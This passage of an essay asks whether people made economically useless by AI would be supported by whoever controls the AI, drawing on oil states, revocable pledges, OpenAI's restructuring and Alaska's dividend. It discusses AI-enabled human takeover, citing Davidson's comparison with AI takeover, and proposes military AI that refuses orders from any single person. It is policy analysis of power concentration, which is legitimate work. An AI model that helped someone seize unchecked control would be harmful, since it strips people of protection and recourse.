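In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argues that anyone who used AI to seize control of the world would probably be a worse person than average. Someone who respected the law and other people's freedom would be less likely to try. The people most willing to do it would tend to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and some might want revenge or enjoy cruelty.

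Davidson also gives the best reply to this worry. People often treat others badly because they want something from them, and a ruler with everything has less to gain that way. But this applies only to cruelty that serves a purpose. For a vengeful ruler, AI would make revenge as easy as kindness. Scrupulous people may also refuse to seize power even when they could, leaving it to less scrupulous people. Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

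A generous ruler's heir may not be generous. Suppose each new ruler has a 95 per cent chance of continuing to support everyone. The chance that the support has never stopped is 60 per cent after ten successions and 36 per cent after twenty. The Highland families who sold their estates could not make the buyers take on their duties. Similarly, a ruler's grandchild who had never needed anyone might question why the family still supported millions of strangers.

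A ruler whom technology kept alive indefinitely would have no heirs, but she could still lose interest in the people she supported. She could abandon them without ever deciding to, by leaving an allowance unchanged while rents rose, or by closing a clinic because the population was falling. Each decision could seem reasonable to her, and after a century few people might be left.

### Countries that live on oil

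Some governments already get most of their money from oil and need few citizens to produce it. They still need people for much else, including their armies, so they are only a partial guide to a world with labour-replacing AI. But they show how rulers behave when most of their people bring in little revenue and there is plenty of money to help them.

Norway is the optimists' favourite example. According to Drago and Laine, its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. But Norwegians had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and a critical press before anyone found oil there, so they could insist on a share. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway's government also gets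 only about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, so it still needs people to work and pay taxes, and it may not be much of a guide to how a government without that need would behave.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a fairer comparison, because neither was a democracy. From 1995 to 2014 each earned just over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had a single ruler for decades. In Oman, under Sultan Qaboos, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, which Teodoro Obiang has ruled since 1979, they fell from 263 to 109.

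Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, argue that the main difference was fear of revolt. Marxist rebels were fighting in the Omani region of Dhofar when Qaboos overthrew his father in 1970. He fought them with soldiers but also built roads, clinics and schools to win people over. Eibl and Hertog also tested the idea across countries and conclude that such threats push the rulers of oil states to spend more on their people. Fear may not be the whole explanation, because Qaboos went on expanding services for decades after the rebels lost in the mid-1970s. He may have been proud of what he had built, or remembered how close he came to losing the country.

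Other Gulf rulers have spent more when they had reason to worry. As protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of extra spending. Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (roughly $3,500) and more than a year of free basic food, officially to celebrate national anniversaries.

Equatorial Guinea is the hardest case for the idea that people will be generous once they can easily afford it. Income per head grew by an average of 40 per cent a year from 1996 to 2004, according to the World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea Country Economic Memorandum* (2025). Eight years at that rate would multiply income almost fifteenfold. Yet the World Bank's *From Wealth to Inclusion* (2025) reports that nearly half the population still lives below the national poverty line. About a quarter of the people have no electricity and a third have no piped water, according to the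 World Bank's country summary, *Equatorial Guinea*.

The sharp fall in oil income since 2014 explains some of today's poverty, but the president's family didn't lack money during the boom. American prosecutors accused Obiang's son, then a minister with an official salary of less than $100,000 a year, of acquiring more than $300 million in assets through corruption. His purchases included a mansion in Malibu and Michael Jackson memorabilia.

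The Gulf monarchies also complicate the claim that rulers look after the people they need. About 1.5 million of Kuwait's 4.5 million residents are citizens, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026). Citizens receive free health care and schooling, and most who have jobs work for the government. Foreigners do most of the other work. Under a sponsorship system called kafala, a migrant's right to stay has traditionally depended on one employer, and migrants who strike risk deportation. So Gulf governments treat their own citizens better than the foreigners their economies depend on most.

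Citizens have two advantages over migrants. They could cause trouble for the ruler, who can't easily deport them all, and he regards them as his people. The second advantage might last even once he has robot guards, which is encouraging for anyone whose labour AI makes worthless, but he also has a say in who counts as his people.

A ruler can stay generous to "her people" and still save money by reducing the number of people who count as hers. Kuwait has taken citizenship from more than 50,000 people in recent years, according to Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026). That is about one person for every thirty citizens it has now. Local media reported that a billionaire, Mahmoud Haidar, was among them. The government says it is dealing with forgery and fraud, but the Gulf Centre for Human Rights concluded that the campaign broke international standards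 (Stockwood, 2026, *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements*). Much of the campaign took place after the emir suspended parliament in 2024.

### Promises made while people still have leverage

As long as people can still fight, a ruler has a selfish reason to share a lot of her wealth. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that giving people a large share of a country's oil money can prevent conflict, while a small share can trigger it. Direct payments to individuals prevent conflict best. But Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect anyone for long once AI was powerful. A ruler can take back what she conceded under pressure, AI could help her find plots early, and cheap armed drones could defeat an uprising.

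The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that European elites faced a version of this difficulty in the nineteenth century. Elites could promise a rebellious crowd a better deal, but the crowd knew they could break the promise once it dispersed. Extending the vote was more believable because it gave people a lasting way to press their demands. By that reasoning, people who expect to lose their leverage should ask for something that will still protect them afterwards.

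The Anthropic founders' pledges don't meet this standard, because each founder can revoke their own. OpenAI once had a stronger arrangement. As *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* explains, investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and all further profits would go to a nonprofit. If investors had put in $10 billion and the company eventually paid out $100 trillion, they would have kept at most $1 trillion and the nonprofit at least $99 trillion. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap and left the nonprofit with a 26 per cent stake, which would bring it $26 trillion in the same example, although it may receive more shares if the company grows enough.

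The nonprofit might have done worse without the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal power over the charity's assets and negotiated before allowing the change. The original promise lasted about six years, and the company replaced it before it had vast profits to share.

Even a legal promise can be weaker than it looks. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The state's constitution stops politicians from spending the fund's principal, but it doesn't guarantee the dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Alaskans still receive a dividend, probably because politicians who abolished it would lose their seats.

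Laws restrain a ruler only if somebody can enforce them. A tax on AI companies or a constitutional right to an income would depend on courts, and a court could do little against someone who commands all the robots that would carry out its orders. Any arrangement meant to protect people after they are no longer needed must therefore settle who commands the machines. For example, a legislature and a court might both have to agree before anyone could retrain the army's AI or stop the payments, and the AI could refuse such orders from anyone acting alone. This wouldn't depend on one person staying generous, though it might fail if the AI were unreliable or if one person gained control of both institutions.

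As a smaller first step, Alexander suggests that the American government check whether AI models are instructed to obey their company or the government when the two conflict. Putting the government first would help ordinary people only as long as they could still vote it out.

Citizens of democracies can still demand such arrangements because they vote and work, and because soldiers might refuse an unlawful order. Most people have less influence. Only about one person in eight lives in a liberal democracy, and hardly any country lets foreigners vote in its national elections. If Americans won a guaranteed share of the wealth from AI, Nigerians might still have to rely on charity.

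Some owners might accept limits now that they would reject later. Nobody yet knows who will control the most powerful AI, so an owner who gives up the right to rule alone protects herself in case a rival wins. An owner who intends to keep her pledge loses little by making it irrevocable, apart from some freedom to change her plans.
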